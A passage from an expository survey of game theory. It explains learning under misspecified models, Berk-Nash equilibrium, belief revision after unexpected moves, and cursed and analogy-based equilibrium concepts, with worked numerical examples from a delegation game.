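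They also show which equilibria are stable. An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is strictly better than every other under every best-fitting belief. For any probability below 1, a player settles on that action with at least that probability if her starting beliefs are close enough to the best-fitting ones. The player 2 who chooses between the "weak-check" and "strong-check" descriptions has two such equilibria, always skipping and always checking.

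Her third equilibrium, in which she checks about 28% of her jobs, is unstable. If she happens to have checked a larger share so far, the strong-check description fits better and she checks more, while after a smaller share the weak-check description fits better and she checks less. Early luck can therefore determine whether she ends up with 2 or 2.6 per job, and whether player 1 should delegate to her.

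Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when players think their actions don't affect results, play has some chance of settling on any uniformly strict equilibrium, from any starting belief that rules out none of their descriptions of the game. Such a player learns the same thing from a result whichever action she took, so an early run of luck can lead her to any of these equilibria. This may fail for other players. In one of their examples, the only equilibrium is uniformly strict, but some starting beliefs never lead to it.

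Even when players never settle on one action, the share of the time they take each action sometimes converges. Nyarko's monopolist, for example, keeps switching between her two prices. She charges the high price whenever she has charged it less than 1/36 of the time, because her data then make it look better, and switches to the low price once she has charged the high one more often than that. Each new choice changes the overall share by less than the one before, so the share converges to 1/36. Esponda and Pouzo prove such results by treating the share as moving continuously towards the action that currently seems best.

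Even a small error can lead to a badly wrong belief. In an example from Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, a person's chance of success is her effort times her ability, plus a base rate that she underestimates. Suppose her ability is 0.2 but she thinks it might be 0.4, and she believes the base rate is 0.49 when it is 0.50. As she becomes more certain of her ability, she makes less effort, because testing it seems less useful. At an effort of 0.02, her true chance of success is 0.504. She expects 0.494 if her ability is 0.2 and 0.498 if it is 0.4. The higher ability fits her results better, so even if she comes close to the truth, she drifts away from it again. When she slightly underestimates the base rate and considers several abilities possible, she always ends up believing in the highest.

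### Eliminating actions without solving for the dynamics

Proving that learning settles is often hard. Berk-Nash rationalizability avoids the problem by identifying only which actions a player could keep returning to. For a single player, the procedure starts with a set A of actions and keeps every action that is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in A. It then applies the same test to the actions that remain, and so on. The actions that survive every round are called rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action a player takes infinitely often is rationalizable.

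The overconfident worker can choose any effort from 0 to 1. She infers a return of 0.5 from data on an effort of 0, and 0.667 from data on an effort of 1. Any mixture of efforts gives something in between. Since her best effort equals the return she infers, only efforts from 0.5 to 0.667 remain after the first round. From data on those efforts, she infers returns from 0.6 to 0.625, so the second round leaves only efforts in that range. The third leaves 0.615 to 0.619. Further rounds narrow the range to 0.618, so her effort must converge to it, whatever she first believed about the return.

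The procedure doesn't always eliminate actions. For the monopolist, data from either price make the other look better, so both survive. Player 2's Check and Skip also survive, since each generates data that support choosing it. In games, the data come from mixtures of everyone's actions. When players have correct models of a two-player game, the procedure rules out no more than ordinary rationalizability, which allows any action that players could justify by reasoning about each other's rationality.

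### When today's choice changes tomorrow's situation

In the learning models so far, each round repeats the same game. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extended Berk-Nash equilibrium to a single player whose choices also affect her next situation. In each period she sees the current state s and chooses an action x, and the next state is s′ with probability Q(s′ | s, x). Her model contains candidates Qθ for these probabilities. She maximises the discounted sum of her payoffs.

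An equilibrium is a distribution m(s, x) that gives the long-run frequency of each combination of state and action. The conditions of optimal choice and best fit carry over from the one-shot version, except that the player now looks ahead when she chooses, and the measure of fit uses the frequencies m(s, x) as weights. A new third condition, stationarity, requires the states to recur at the frequencies that her actions and the true probabilities Q produce.

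In a variant of the example, player 2's successes carry over from one job to the next, perhaps because a finished job leaves her tools in good order. Her chance of success is now 0.2, plus 0.2 if she checks, plus 0.4 if the last job succeeded. She overlooks the effect of the last job and believes that the chance is some constant θ, plus 0.2 if she checks. Esponda and Pouzo have a similar example, in which a person doesn't realise that today's performance depends on yesterday's.

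A check costs 1 and raises the chance of success by 0.2, which is worth 0.8 on the current job, so she skips it. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the effects on later jobs raise the check's true value to 0.8/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.25, so she should always check. If she never checks, one job in three succeeds and she earns 1.33 per job on average. Her model fits these results with θ = 1/3 and predicts that she would earn only 1.13 by checking. If she always checked, two thirds of her jobs would succeed and she would earn 1.67.

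The long-run frequencies matter because her own behaviour determines which states she learns from. When she skips the checks, most of her jobs follow a failure, so work seems hard. When she checks, most of them follow a success, and her estimate of θ rises to 0.467. But she never attributes the improvement to the checks, so she would stop checking, and the only equilibrium is never to check.

Showing that learning leads to such an equilibrium is harder than in the one-shot case. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles into stable frequencies, these form an equilibrium when the player thinks that the current state doesn't affect the next one (as player 2 does here), when the data determine her belief whatever she does, or when every state keeps recurring. If none of these conditions holds, her long-run behaviour may not be optimal under any fixed belief, even if her model contains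 the truth. In a one-shot problem, the chance to learn can only make an action more attractive, but when states change, an action can change both her belief and her situation, and the combination may leave her worse off.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and at least one description the player considers allows for everything that can happen. An equilibrium may not exist if there are infinitely many states. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the process has no stable long-run frequencies, so no distribution can meet the stationarity condition.

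Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, show how to compute these equilibria. For any description, a linear program finds the player's best plan. Further linear equations give the true frequencies of states and actions under that plan, and these frequencies determine which description fits best. It is hard to find a plan and a description that support each other, because a tiny change in belief can switch the best plan from one action to another. Zhu and Han smooth out these jumps by rewarding the player slightly for randomising, so that each description has exactly one best plan.

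One proposed method for learning while acting treats the choice between descriptions like a choice between slot machines. It drops implausible descriptions and searches more finely among promising ones. In the proposers' simulations, it converges to the best-fitting description. Their work considers only one decision maker, as a first step towards games with several.

A single decision maker never gains on average from a wrong model, and *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) derives an upper limit on her loss. In games, a wrong model can benefit a player because others respond to it. Suppose checking lowers player 2's payoff by 2 instead of 1 in the delegation game. If she knows the true success rates, she skips checking, player 1 keeps the job, and she gets 0. If she wrongly thinks that unchecked jobs succeed only 30% of the time, she always checks.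 Once player 1 knows this, he delegates, and she gets 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. Since she never skips checking, she doesn't find out that she is wrong. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) uses true equilibrium payoffs in this way to study which wrong models could spread through a population.

### Players who distrust their own models

Players who know they might be wrong may act more cautiously, which can stop them from learning. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) found that players who dislike not knowing the odds are more inclined to keep doing what they already do. For example, suppose player 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2 always checks and a 20% chance that she never does. Delegating is worth 3.28 to him on average and keeping the job is worth 3, so he would normally delegate. But if he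 judges each action by its worst case, delegating is worth only 2, so he keeps the job and never finds out what she does.

He still assumes that one of his two possibilities is true. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, drops that assumption. Formenti's players have conjectures about how others behave but suspect that all of them are wrong. In a simple version with a single conjecture q, a player values an action at

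min over p of [ expected payoff under p + λ D(p, q) ],

where p is any alternative to q, D measures how far p is from q, and λ is her confidence in q. She imagines that things are worse than q predicts, but gives less weight to alternatives that are further from it. In equilibrium, each player's action is the best one by this measure, and nothing she observes rules out her conjectures.

This kind of caution can eliminate a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise, because such an equilibrium requires them to be indifferent between the actions they mix. If player 2 checks with probability 0.625, player 1 expects 3 from delegating, the same as from keeping the job. But with λ = 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance, he values delegating at only about 2.69, because its payoff depends on a conjecture he doesn't fully trust. He therefore keeps the job instead of mixing,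 even though his conjecture is correct.

Formenti proves that better feedback can only shrink the set of equilibrium actions. More cautious players don't always have more equilibria, even though caution discourages them from trying alternatives. The theory covers only one-shot games, in which each player chooses a complete plan at the start. It doesn't determine how a player who distrusts her model should revise her conjectures when another player's move surprises her partway through a game.

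## What to believe after a move that was thought impossible

Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will keep the job, and then a job arrives. She can't use Bayes' rule to update her belief, because she would have to divide by the probability she gave to a job arriving, which is zero. She can't keep her old belief either, since it implies that she has no job.

Requiring her to believe the models that best fit her data doesn't help. While player 1 keeps every job, all her models of the effects of checks fit equally well. If jobs arrive and every model she considers rules that out, every model has infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence, so they are tied again.

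### When one observation rules out a model

Trouble can start even if only one of a player's models excludes something that can happen. Esponda and Pouzo's example of a decision problem without an equilibrium, with its actions A and B, is of this type. Their example leaves the payoffs open, so let A and B be two machines and let the uncertain outcome be a breakdown, which costs 4. Running A costs 1 more than running B. Machine A breaks down in a quarter of all periods and B in three quarters. The agent considers only two models, which give these average costs:

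| | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 3 |
| "A never breaks down, B does so 3/4 of the time" | 1 | 3 |
| "Both break down 1/4 of the time" | 2 | 1 |

If she initially believes that A never breaks down, she uses A until it does, which takes four periods on average. Bayes' rule then gives that model probability zero, and she switches to B for good. B breaks down three times as often as her remaining model predicts. The rejected model predicts B's breakdown rate exactly, but no amount of data can raise its probability above zero. She ends up paying 3 per period instead of 2 because she rejected the model that would have led her to keep using A.

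Her behaviour has settled, but not on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, since the discarded model fits the data from B perfectly and implies that A is the best choice. Esponda and Pouzo point out that their existence condition would hold if she also considered models in which A breaks down with any probability up to some small limit. With a limit of 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which she uses A about 71% of the time. A breakdown is unlikely under these models but not impossible, so seeing one can't rule them all out.

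### A slip or a wrong model

Player 2 can explain an unexpected job by supposing either that Player 1 delegated it by mistake or that he had a good reason that her favoured model leaves out.

Suppose that in the first delegation game she gives probability 0.99 to "checking does nothing" and 0.01 to "checking adds 0.4 to the chance of success". She believes that player 1 knows which is true. If checks work, she expects him to delegate with probability 0.9, and if they don't, only by a slip, which has probability s. When a job arrives, her probability that checks work becomes

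0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × s).

With s = 0.001, this probability is about 0.90. She expects a check to raise the chance of success by 0.36, which is more than the 0.25 she needs, so she checks. With s = 0.05, the probability is only about 0.15 and the expected rise is 0.06, so she skips the check. She checks only if the slip rate is below about 0.0055. She sees the same move and has the same initial doubts about her model in both cases, so her choice depends on how careful she thinks player 1 is.

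The two explanations also lead to different predictions about the next round. A slip is no reason to expect another slip, but a player 1 who knows that checks work will probably delegate again. If slips in different rounds are independent and a second job arrives in the next round, her probability that checks work rises to about 0.77, even with a slip rate of 0.05, and she then checks.

However, the 0.9 depends on what player 1 expects her to do. If he expects her to skip, he has no reason to delegate even when he knows that checks work. He then delegates only by a slip under both models, so her probability that checks work stays at 0.01, and she does skip. A slip rate of 0.001 therefore allows two stable patterns. Either he delegates when checks work and she takes a job as evidence that they do, or he never delegates on purpose and she learns nothing from a job.

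### Trembles

In a sequential equilibrium, players interpret every unexpected move as a mistake, or "tremble". If player 2 assigns probability zero to "checking adds 0.4", trembles in player 1's moves can't raise that probability.

One could also let the model tremble, by giving "checking adds 0.4" a small probability d that goes to zero along with the slip rate s. She then checks if d is at least about 1.85 times s. Her choice depends on the ratio of d to s, which nothing in the game determines. Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, raised a similar worry about ruling out equilibria in general. An analyst may hesitate to reject an outcome that can be rejected in one game but not in games arbitrarily close to it.

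Trembles also permit some strange inferences. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs something to try. The risky option pays off occasionally if it is good and never if it is bad. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs. A single payoff proves that the risky option is good, so a player who has received one should choose the risky option from then on.

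Yet in one sequential equilibrium, a player who unexpectedly returns to the safe option convinces the other player that he has had a payoff, and the other then chooses the risky option forever. For this belief to be true, the first player must have made a choice that was certainly bad for him. Trembles allow the belief because they can make players who have had a payoff far more likely to slip than players who haven't.

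Renault and colleagues therefore require that when a player returns to the safe option, the others always believe that the player's earlier attempts failed. Equilibria with such beliefs always exist, but the players have to randomise for some costs and probabilities.

### Models held in reserve

A player can decide in advance what she would believe if her model failed, instead of imagining slips. A conditional probability system, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, specifies what she would believe after every possible event, including events of probability zero. These beliefs must follow from one another by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In a related approach, the player has a ranked list of models and uses the highest-ranked one that events have not ruled out.

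Suppose player 2's first model implies that player 1 never delegates. If a delegated job arrives, she turns to the next model in her ranking. She checks the job if, in that model, checks work and he knows it, and skips the check if checks are useless and he delegated by mistake. Her choice therefore depends on how she ranks the models, which the theory doesn't specify. The ranking matters only when her first model rules out what happened. If that model allows for one such mistake in a billion, a delegated job doesn't refute it.

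The rule in Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, covers both unlikely and impossible events. The player has several models, a probability for each, and a threshold between 0 and 1. She proceeds as follows:

1. At first she acts on the most probable model alone.
2. If that model gave the news a probability above the threshold, she keeps it and updates by Bayes' rule within it.
3. Otherwise she uses the news to update the probabilities of all her models, and adopts whichever is now the most probable.

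Suppose player 2 starts out certain that checks do nothing, and the test's threshold is 0.01. If her slip rate is 0.05, a delegated job passes the test and she skips the check. If it is 0.001, the job fails the test, "checking adds 0.4" becomes the more probable model, and she checks. An ordinary Bayesian would make the same choices at both of these slip rates, but a different one at 0.007, where the probability that checks work is 0.565. The Bayesian averages the two models, expects checking to add 0.23, and skips, whereas Ortoleva's player adopts the more probable model entirely and checks.

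Ortoleva's approach gives up dynamic consistency, which requires a player to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. Before the game, player 2 plans to skip if a job arrives, because checking does nothing in her current model. When a job does arrive, which happens at the slip rate of 0.001, she drops that model and checks. Player 1 can therefore no longer predict her choice from her plan.

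Someone who knew her rule could also make money from her. At a slip rate of 0.001, she would sell a ticket that pays $1 if player 1 delegates and checks work for almost nothing, and she would pay a tenth of a cent for one that pays $1 if he delegates. If he delegates, she collects $1 on the second ticket but spends it buying back the first, which she is now sure will pay. She loses a tenth of a cent whether or not he delegates. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that such guaranteed losses are small for people who rarely change models.

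*Hypothesis testing equilibrium in signalling games* (Sun, 2019) uses Ortoleva's rule to define an equilibrium for signalling games, where one player sends a message and another responds. If the receiver reconsiders her model only after messages of probability zero, every such equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, though some sequential equilibria are ruled out. If she also reconsiders it after unlikely messages, the result may not be a sequential equilibrium.

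Replacing failed models can bring players close to subgame perfection. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, players in an endlessly repeated game keep testing their hypotheses about each other's strategies and replace those that fail. Their strategies are close to a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game all but a small fraction of the time. But these players are wrong only about each other's strategies. To correct her error about checks, player 2 would need a reserve model in which checks work. Ortoleva assumes that for every possible event, the player has at least one model that allows it.

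### Forward induction

Forward induction, which treats a surprising move as deliberate, eliminates (Keep, Skip) in the hidden-information game, where player 2 can't tell a hard job from an easy one. Player 1 could gain by delegating the hard job but never by delegating the easy one, so if he unexpectedly delegates a job, player 2 should conclude that it is the hard one and check it. Player 1 can foresee this, so he delegates the hard job.

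This argument holds only if she is right about his payoffs. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that even a tiny disagreement about those payoffs can leave several possible outcomes instead of one.

Even when players know the payoffs, experience needn't teach them to reason this way. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, analyse large populations in which long-lived, patient players meet new opponents each round, see how each of their games ends, and experiment when they expect the information to pay off. In one of their games, player 1 can stay out or enter in one of two ways. If he enters, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing how he entered. If he stays out, both get 0. The other payoffs are these, player 1's first:

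| Player 2's response | Player 1 enters by In1 | Player 1 enters by In2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |
| R | −1, 1 | −5, −1 |

In1 is always worse for player 1 than staying out, so forward induction implies that a player 1 who enters has chosen In2. Player 2 should therefore respond with L, and player 1 should enter. But a newcomer doesn't know how people in player 2's role respond, and he can find out by entering either way. If he thinks the probability of R is above 3/7, he expects to lose less by testing with In1 than with In2. Most entries may then be In1, in which case player 2 is right to respond with R and experienced players are right to stay out.

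The easy job can serve the same purpose in the hidden-information game. Delegating it lowers player 1's payoff by only 0.3, whatever player 2 does, and lets him see how she treats the jobs she gets. He expects to lose less by testing her with the easy job than with the hard one if he thinks she checks less than about 44% of the time. If most unexpected jobs come from such tests, most are easy, and she is right to skip. If we treat the average payoffs as certain, (Keep, Skip) meets the conditions under which Clark and colleagues prove that play can settle on an equilibrium, given suitable starting beliefs. Both players must be able to see afterwards which job it was and whether she checked.

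Players may also have too little data to learn which moves others avoid. In another of Clark and colleagues' examples, player 3 moves whenever player 1 enters, even if player 2 then stays out. Player 2 has two ways to enter, but never uses one of them because it is always worse than the other and reveals nothing more. She seldom gets to move and has little reason to experiment, so most people in player 3's role never see her enter. They can keep believing that she would use the worse way, and their planned response keeps players 1 and 2 from entering.

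These results don't make forward induction useless. In signalling games, learning models make similar predictions to those of forward induction.

### Choices that are right under every explanation

Under sequential equilibrium, an analyst can justify a planned response to a surprise with any one consistent belief. Igal Milchtaich's *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2023) requires the response to be optimal under every consistent belief, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between explanations.

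Let x be a list of strategies, and consider an information set that play doesn't reach under x. An explanation for reaching it is a set 𝒜 of actions, no two from the same information set, that would make it possible to get there if players took them for certain and otherwise followed x. The explanation is minimal if no smaller part of 𝒜 would be enough. Write x^𝒜 for the strategies x with the actions in 𝒜 made certain. Then x is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if, at every information set of every player i,

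uᵢ(x^𝒜) ≥ uᵢ(x^(𝒜 ∪ {a}))

for every action a available there and every minimal explanation 𝒜, where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff. At an information set on the path, the only minimal explanation is that nobody deviated, and beliefs follow from Bayes' rule as usual.

In Bonanno's example, player 3 moves after a, or after b followed by d or e. The strategies prescribe c for player 1, and d after b. If player 3 gets to move, the minimal explanation is either that player 1 chose a or that he chose b. Since b is enough to explain the move, player 3 doesn't need to consider that e was also chosen. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, a 2017 computer science paper, had used a stricter test. In its "strong sequential equilibrium", a choice at an information set that play can't reach must be optimal under every possible belief.

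Milchtaich proves that a list of strategies is an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every consistent system of beliefs. The proof uses the fact that all consistent beliefs are weighted averages of the beliefs from minimal explanations. A choice that is best under each of those beliefs is also best under any average of them.

In the hidden-information game, (Keep, Skip) fails this test. A delegated job has two minimal explanations, that player 1 delegated the hard job or that he delegated the easy one. If the job is easy, player 2 gets a payoff of 3.6 from skipping and 2.6 from checking. If it is hard, she gets 2 from skipping and 2.6 from checking, so Skip is optimal under only one of the explanations. (Keep, Check) also fails, because checking gives her less than skipping if the job is easy. The strategy pair in which player 1 delegates the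 hard job and player 2 checks it passes the test. Player 2 is then on the path and knows that the job is hard, so she gets 2.6 from checking and 2 from skipping. Player 1 gets 3.6, against 3 from keeping the job and 2.7 from delegating the easy one. This is the game's only agnostic sequential equilibrium.

That verdict depends on how one draws the game tree. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to delegate and then, in a separate move, chooses which job to delegate. He plans to keep the job, but to choose the easy one if he does delegate. The only minimal explanation for a delegated job is now that he deviated once, by delegating, and then followed his plan. Player 2 is therefore certain that the job is easy, and skips. Given that she skips, his plan is optimal at both of his moves, so the outcome in which he keeps the job now passes. Milchtaich gives an example with the same structure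 and concedes that forward induction may be more convincing there. In Clark and colleagues' learning model, splitting one player's decision into two consecutive moves does not change where play can settle.

An agnostic sequential equilibrium may also fail to exist. If keeping the job were worth 4 to player 1, he would keep it whatever player 2 planned. But each of her possible plans would still be wrong under one of the explanations, so no list of strategies would be an equilibrium, even though player 1 would clearly keep the job. Milchtaich therefore leaves some choices open and defines the solution as a set of strategy lists, which here contains every list in which player 1 keeps the job. An analyst may exclude a strategy from the set only if some remaining strategy does at least as well at each of the player's information sets, against everything still in the set and under every minimal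 explanation. A solution of this type always exists because the set of all strategies qualifies, although that set gives no prediction.

Sometimes this weaker notion still gives a sharp prediction. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. Player 1 knows which box it is in and offers to sell the information to player 2, who may open one box. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a looser relative of sequential equilibrium, any price from 0 to 50 cents is possible, because player 2 can treat every other price as a sign that the money is in the blue box. With the agnostic requirement, she can't rule out paying, for example, 40 cents, since the money might be in the yellow box and a blind guess is worth only 50 cents to her. The only payoff for player 1 that the theory then predicts for certain is 50 cents.

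One can apply the agnostic test to a possibly wrong model by letting chance decide, at the start of the first delegation game, whether checks work. If player 1 sees the result and player 2 doesn't, a delegated job has two minimal explanations, one in which checks work and one in which they don't. (Keep, Skip) then fails because skipping is wrong if checks work. It fails whether the probability that checks work is 0.01 or one in a million, because the test ignores how likely an explanation is. If player 1 doesn't see the result either, player 2 learns nothing from the delegation about whether checks work. If the probability that they do is 0.01, she skips, and (Keep, Skip) passes. It also passes if her tree contains no case in which checks work, because the test covers only explanations in the tree.

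## Players who miss what other players' moves reveal

A player can know the whole game tree, including its payoffs and probabilities, and still overlook that other players' moves depend on what those players know. Eyster and Rabin's cursed players make this mistake in one-shot games. Of the wrong models players can have in sequential games, economists understand this kind best, because the player's tree is the true one. Nothing that happens is impossible in her model, so trembles can reach every information set, and theorists can derive what she expects there from how the others really behave.

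At least three theories model a player who misses what another player's moves reveal. They differ in what she overlooks and in whether she still overlooks it after seeing the other player move.

### Expecting average behaviour

Philippe Jehiel proposed the first of them in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (2005). His players find it too hard to learn what an opponent does at every single node. Each of them sorts the opponent's nodes into groups, called analogy classes, and learns only the average behaviour in each class. Let P(h) be the probability that play reaches node h, and σ(a | h) the probability that the opponent takes action a there. At every node of a class, the player expects action a with probability

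Σ P(h) σ(a | h) / Σ P(h),

where both sums run over the nodes in the class. In equilibrium, every player chooses optimally at each of her own nodes given these expectations, and the expectations match actual play. Trembles supply the averages for classes that play never reaches. If every node is a class of its own, expectations are right everywhere and the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Jehiel applied the idea to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the pot grows each time one of them continues. In a short version, each player starts with 1. A player who continues loses 1, and the other player gains 3.

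| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 5 |

At move 4, player 2 prefers 6 to 5, so she stops. Player 1 foresees this and stops at move 3, so player 2 stops at move 2 and player 1 stops at move 1. Both get 1 in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, although they could have had 5 each.

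Now suppose each player puts the other's two moves in one class. There is then an equilibrium in which player 1 always continues, while player 2 continues at move 2 and stops at move 4. Player 2 thus continues at half of her moves, and player 1 expects her to continue with probability 0.5 at each. At move 3 he thinks continuing is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 he would get by stopping. At move 1 he thinks continuing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, which is more than the 1 he would get by stopping. Player 2 correctly expects him always to continue, so she waits until move 4 to stop and gets 6.

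Player 1 gets 2, which is more than under subgame perfection but less than the 3 he could get by stopping at move 3. His statistics are accurate, but he doesn't record that player 2 always continues at move 2 and always stops at move 4. Stopping at once is also an equilibrium with the same classes, so lumping moves together makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Learning from what has happened but not from what might

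People often draw the right conclusion from an event they have seen, but ignore what they could infer from it while it is still hypothetical. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, built a solution concept for extensive-form games on this observation. It starts by grouping nodes into coarse sets, the largest groups that could serve as information sets in some game with perfect recall. Two nodes belong to the same coarse set if the same player moves at both, the available actions are the same, and the player's own history up to that point is the same. Chance moves always stay separate.

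A player at information set I expects another player to behave the same way throughout a coarse set F. The probability she gives to action a is

P( a at F | play reaches both I and F ).

Jehiel's formula, applied to the same groups, would leave out I. Because Cohen and Li include it, whenever their player reaches a new information set, she uses only the record of games that reached it. Her expectations about chance moves change in the same way, so she learns correctly from what she sees. Her mistake is to treat moves she hasn't seen as unrelated to what the mover knows. Cohen and Li don't claim that anyone sincerely believes the two are unrelated. They regard the assumption as a shortcut that people take in complicated situations and would not defend if questioned.

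If play never reaches both I and F, the formula is undefined, and the solution is again to use trembles. A player's expectations are "cursed-consistent" if they are the limit of the formula's values along a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies. The same sequence must be used for all information sets, as in Kreps and Wilson's definition. In a sequential cursed equilibrium, expectations are cursed-consistent and each choice is part of a plan that is optimal given the expectations at that information set.

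Every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium. The solution also has the same continuity property as sequential equilibrium. If the payoffs and the chance probabilities in a given tree change gradually towards some limit, and equilibria of the changing games converge, they converge to an equilibrium of the limiting game. (All chance events must keep positive probability in the limit.)

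The definition doesn't require a player's plan to match what she will later do. Cohen and Li illustrate this with Groucho Marx, who resigned from a club because he didn't want to belong to one that would accept him. With probability 1/3 the club is bad, meaning that it wants Groucho but he wouldn't enjoy it, and with probability 2/3 it is good, meaning that he would enjoy it but it doesn't want him. Groucho decides whether to apply, the club decides whether to accept him, and if accepted he confirms his membership or resigns. In Cohen and Li's slides on *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Groucho gets −2 from confirming membership of the bad club, 2 from confirming at the good one, −1 from resigning from either, and 0 if he never joins.

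The club accepts him only if it is the bad one. Groucho knows that it accepts a third of the time but overlooks the connection. He therefore values applying and then confirming at

1/3 × (1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 2) = 2/9,

and applies. When the acceptance arrives, he understands what it means and resigns. Applying costs him 1/3 on average, and he would have done better to stay at home. If Jehiel's player grouped the club's two situations together, he would apply and then confirm.

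Groucho's information is incomplete, but *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) points out that sequential cursed equilibrium can depart from subgame perfection even if everyone sees every move. This happens in the delegation game with an easy and a hard job if player 2 can see which job she has. She checks the hard job but not the easy one. Her two decision nodes offer the same two actions, so they form one coarse set, and player 1 expects her to check equally often at both. Suppose he keeps the job, except that he rarely delegates by mistake, and does so three times as often with the easy job as with the hard one. Player 2 then checks a quarter of the jobs she receives. Player 1 therefore expects 2 + 1.6/4 = 2.4 from delegating the hard job and keeps it, although he would actually get 3.6 because player 2 would always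 check it.

Player 1's mistake is odd because he overlooks the effect of his own choice on player 2's. The prediction also depends on what the actions are called. If player 2's options with an easy job were "test" and "ship" instead of "check" and "skip", the two nodes would fall into separate coarse sets and player 1 would predict her choice correctly. Cohen and Li acknowledge both problems. They recommend using conventional labels where these exist, such as bids or votes, and define a "causal" version in which players have a separate expectation for each action they might take. In that version, player 1 delegates the hard job.

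### Failing to learn even from what has happened

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, keep closer to the original idea of cursedness. In their games, each player may have some private information, called her type, and everyone sees every move. A cursed player goes on underestimating how much the others' moves depend on their types even after she has seen the moves. If she gives type t probability μ(t) and then sees action a, her new belief is

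χ μ(t) + (1 − χ) μ(t) σ(a | t) / Σ μ(t′) σ(a | t′).

The second term contains the correct update by Bayes' rule, and χ measures how strongly she sticks to her earlier belief. With χ = 0 the result is sequential equilibrium, and with χ = 1 she never learns about types. She also predicts later moves using a partly averaged version of the others' strategies, and computes the average from her distorted belief.

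Trembles again determine beliefs off the path, but cursed updating limits which beliefs they can justify. Fong and colleagues analyse a signalling game in which the sender has type 1 with probability 1/4 and type 2 otherwise. In one equilibrium, both types send message B. This requires the receiver to give type 1 a probability of at least 1/3 after message A, which nobody sends. In a sequential equilibrium, suitable trembles can produce any belief after A. But a receiver with cursedness χ always gives type 2 a probability of at least 3χ/4, so the equilibrium disappears when χ exceeds 8/9.

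If no player has private information, there are no types to neglect, so cursed sequential equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium. In the centipede game, it therefore predicts that player 1 stops immediately. Cohen and Li's theory makes the same prediction for a different reason. Player 2 has already moved once when she reaches move 4, so perfect recall prevents moves 2 and 4 from being in the same coarse set.

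### A used car, before and after the seller accepts

The two cursed theories make different predictions in Eyster and Rabin's used-car example, depending on when the buyer decides. Half of all cars are worthless and the other half are worth $3,000 to the buyer, but at the price of $1,000 the seller sells only the worthless ones.

Suppose first that the buyer has to commit herself before she knows whether the seller accepts. Both theories then reduce to ordinary cursed equilibrium, so she agrees to buy if χ exceeds 2/3. (In Cohen and Li's theory, χ is the weight a player puts on her neglectful expectations, and the correct ones get the rest. With three or more players, the two theories can differ even in one-shot games, because Cohen and Li's players also overlook connections among the others' moves.)

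Now the seller announces his decision first. If he accepts, the buyer in a sequential cursed equilibrium infers that the car is a lemon and refuses, however cursed she is. In a cursed sequential equilibrium, she only lowers the probability that the car is good from 1/2 to χ/2, so she values it at $1,500χ and buys if χ exceeds 2/3, as before. Analogy-based expectations also predict a purchase in both versions of the game if she groups the seller's two situations together.

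| Theory | Centipede game | Buyer decides first | Buyer sees acceptance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | Stops at once | Refuses | Refuses |
| Analogy-based expectations, moves grouped | Can reach move 4 | Buys | Buys |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium, χ = 1 | Stops at once | Buys | Refuses |
| Cursed sequential equilibrium, χ = 1 | Stops at once | Buys | Buys |

Fong and colleagues' buyer can also change her beliefs when she hears the same thing twice. Suppose χ is 0.8 and the seller has to confirm his acceptance before she decides. After the first acceptance, she thinks the car is good with probability 0.4 and values it at $1,200. After the second, the probability is 0.32 and the value is $960, so she refuses. The confirmation contains no new information, because a seller who accepts once will always accept again. In Fong and colleagues' own example, a broadcaster truthfully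 announces the state of the world twice, and some players act on the news only after the second announcement.

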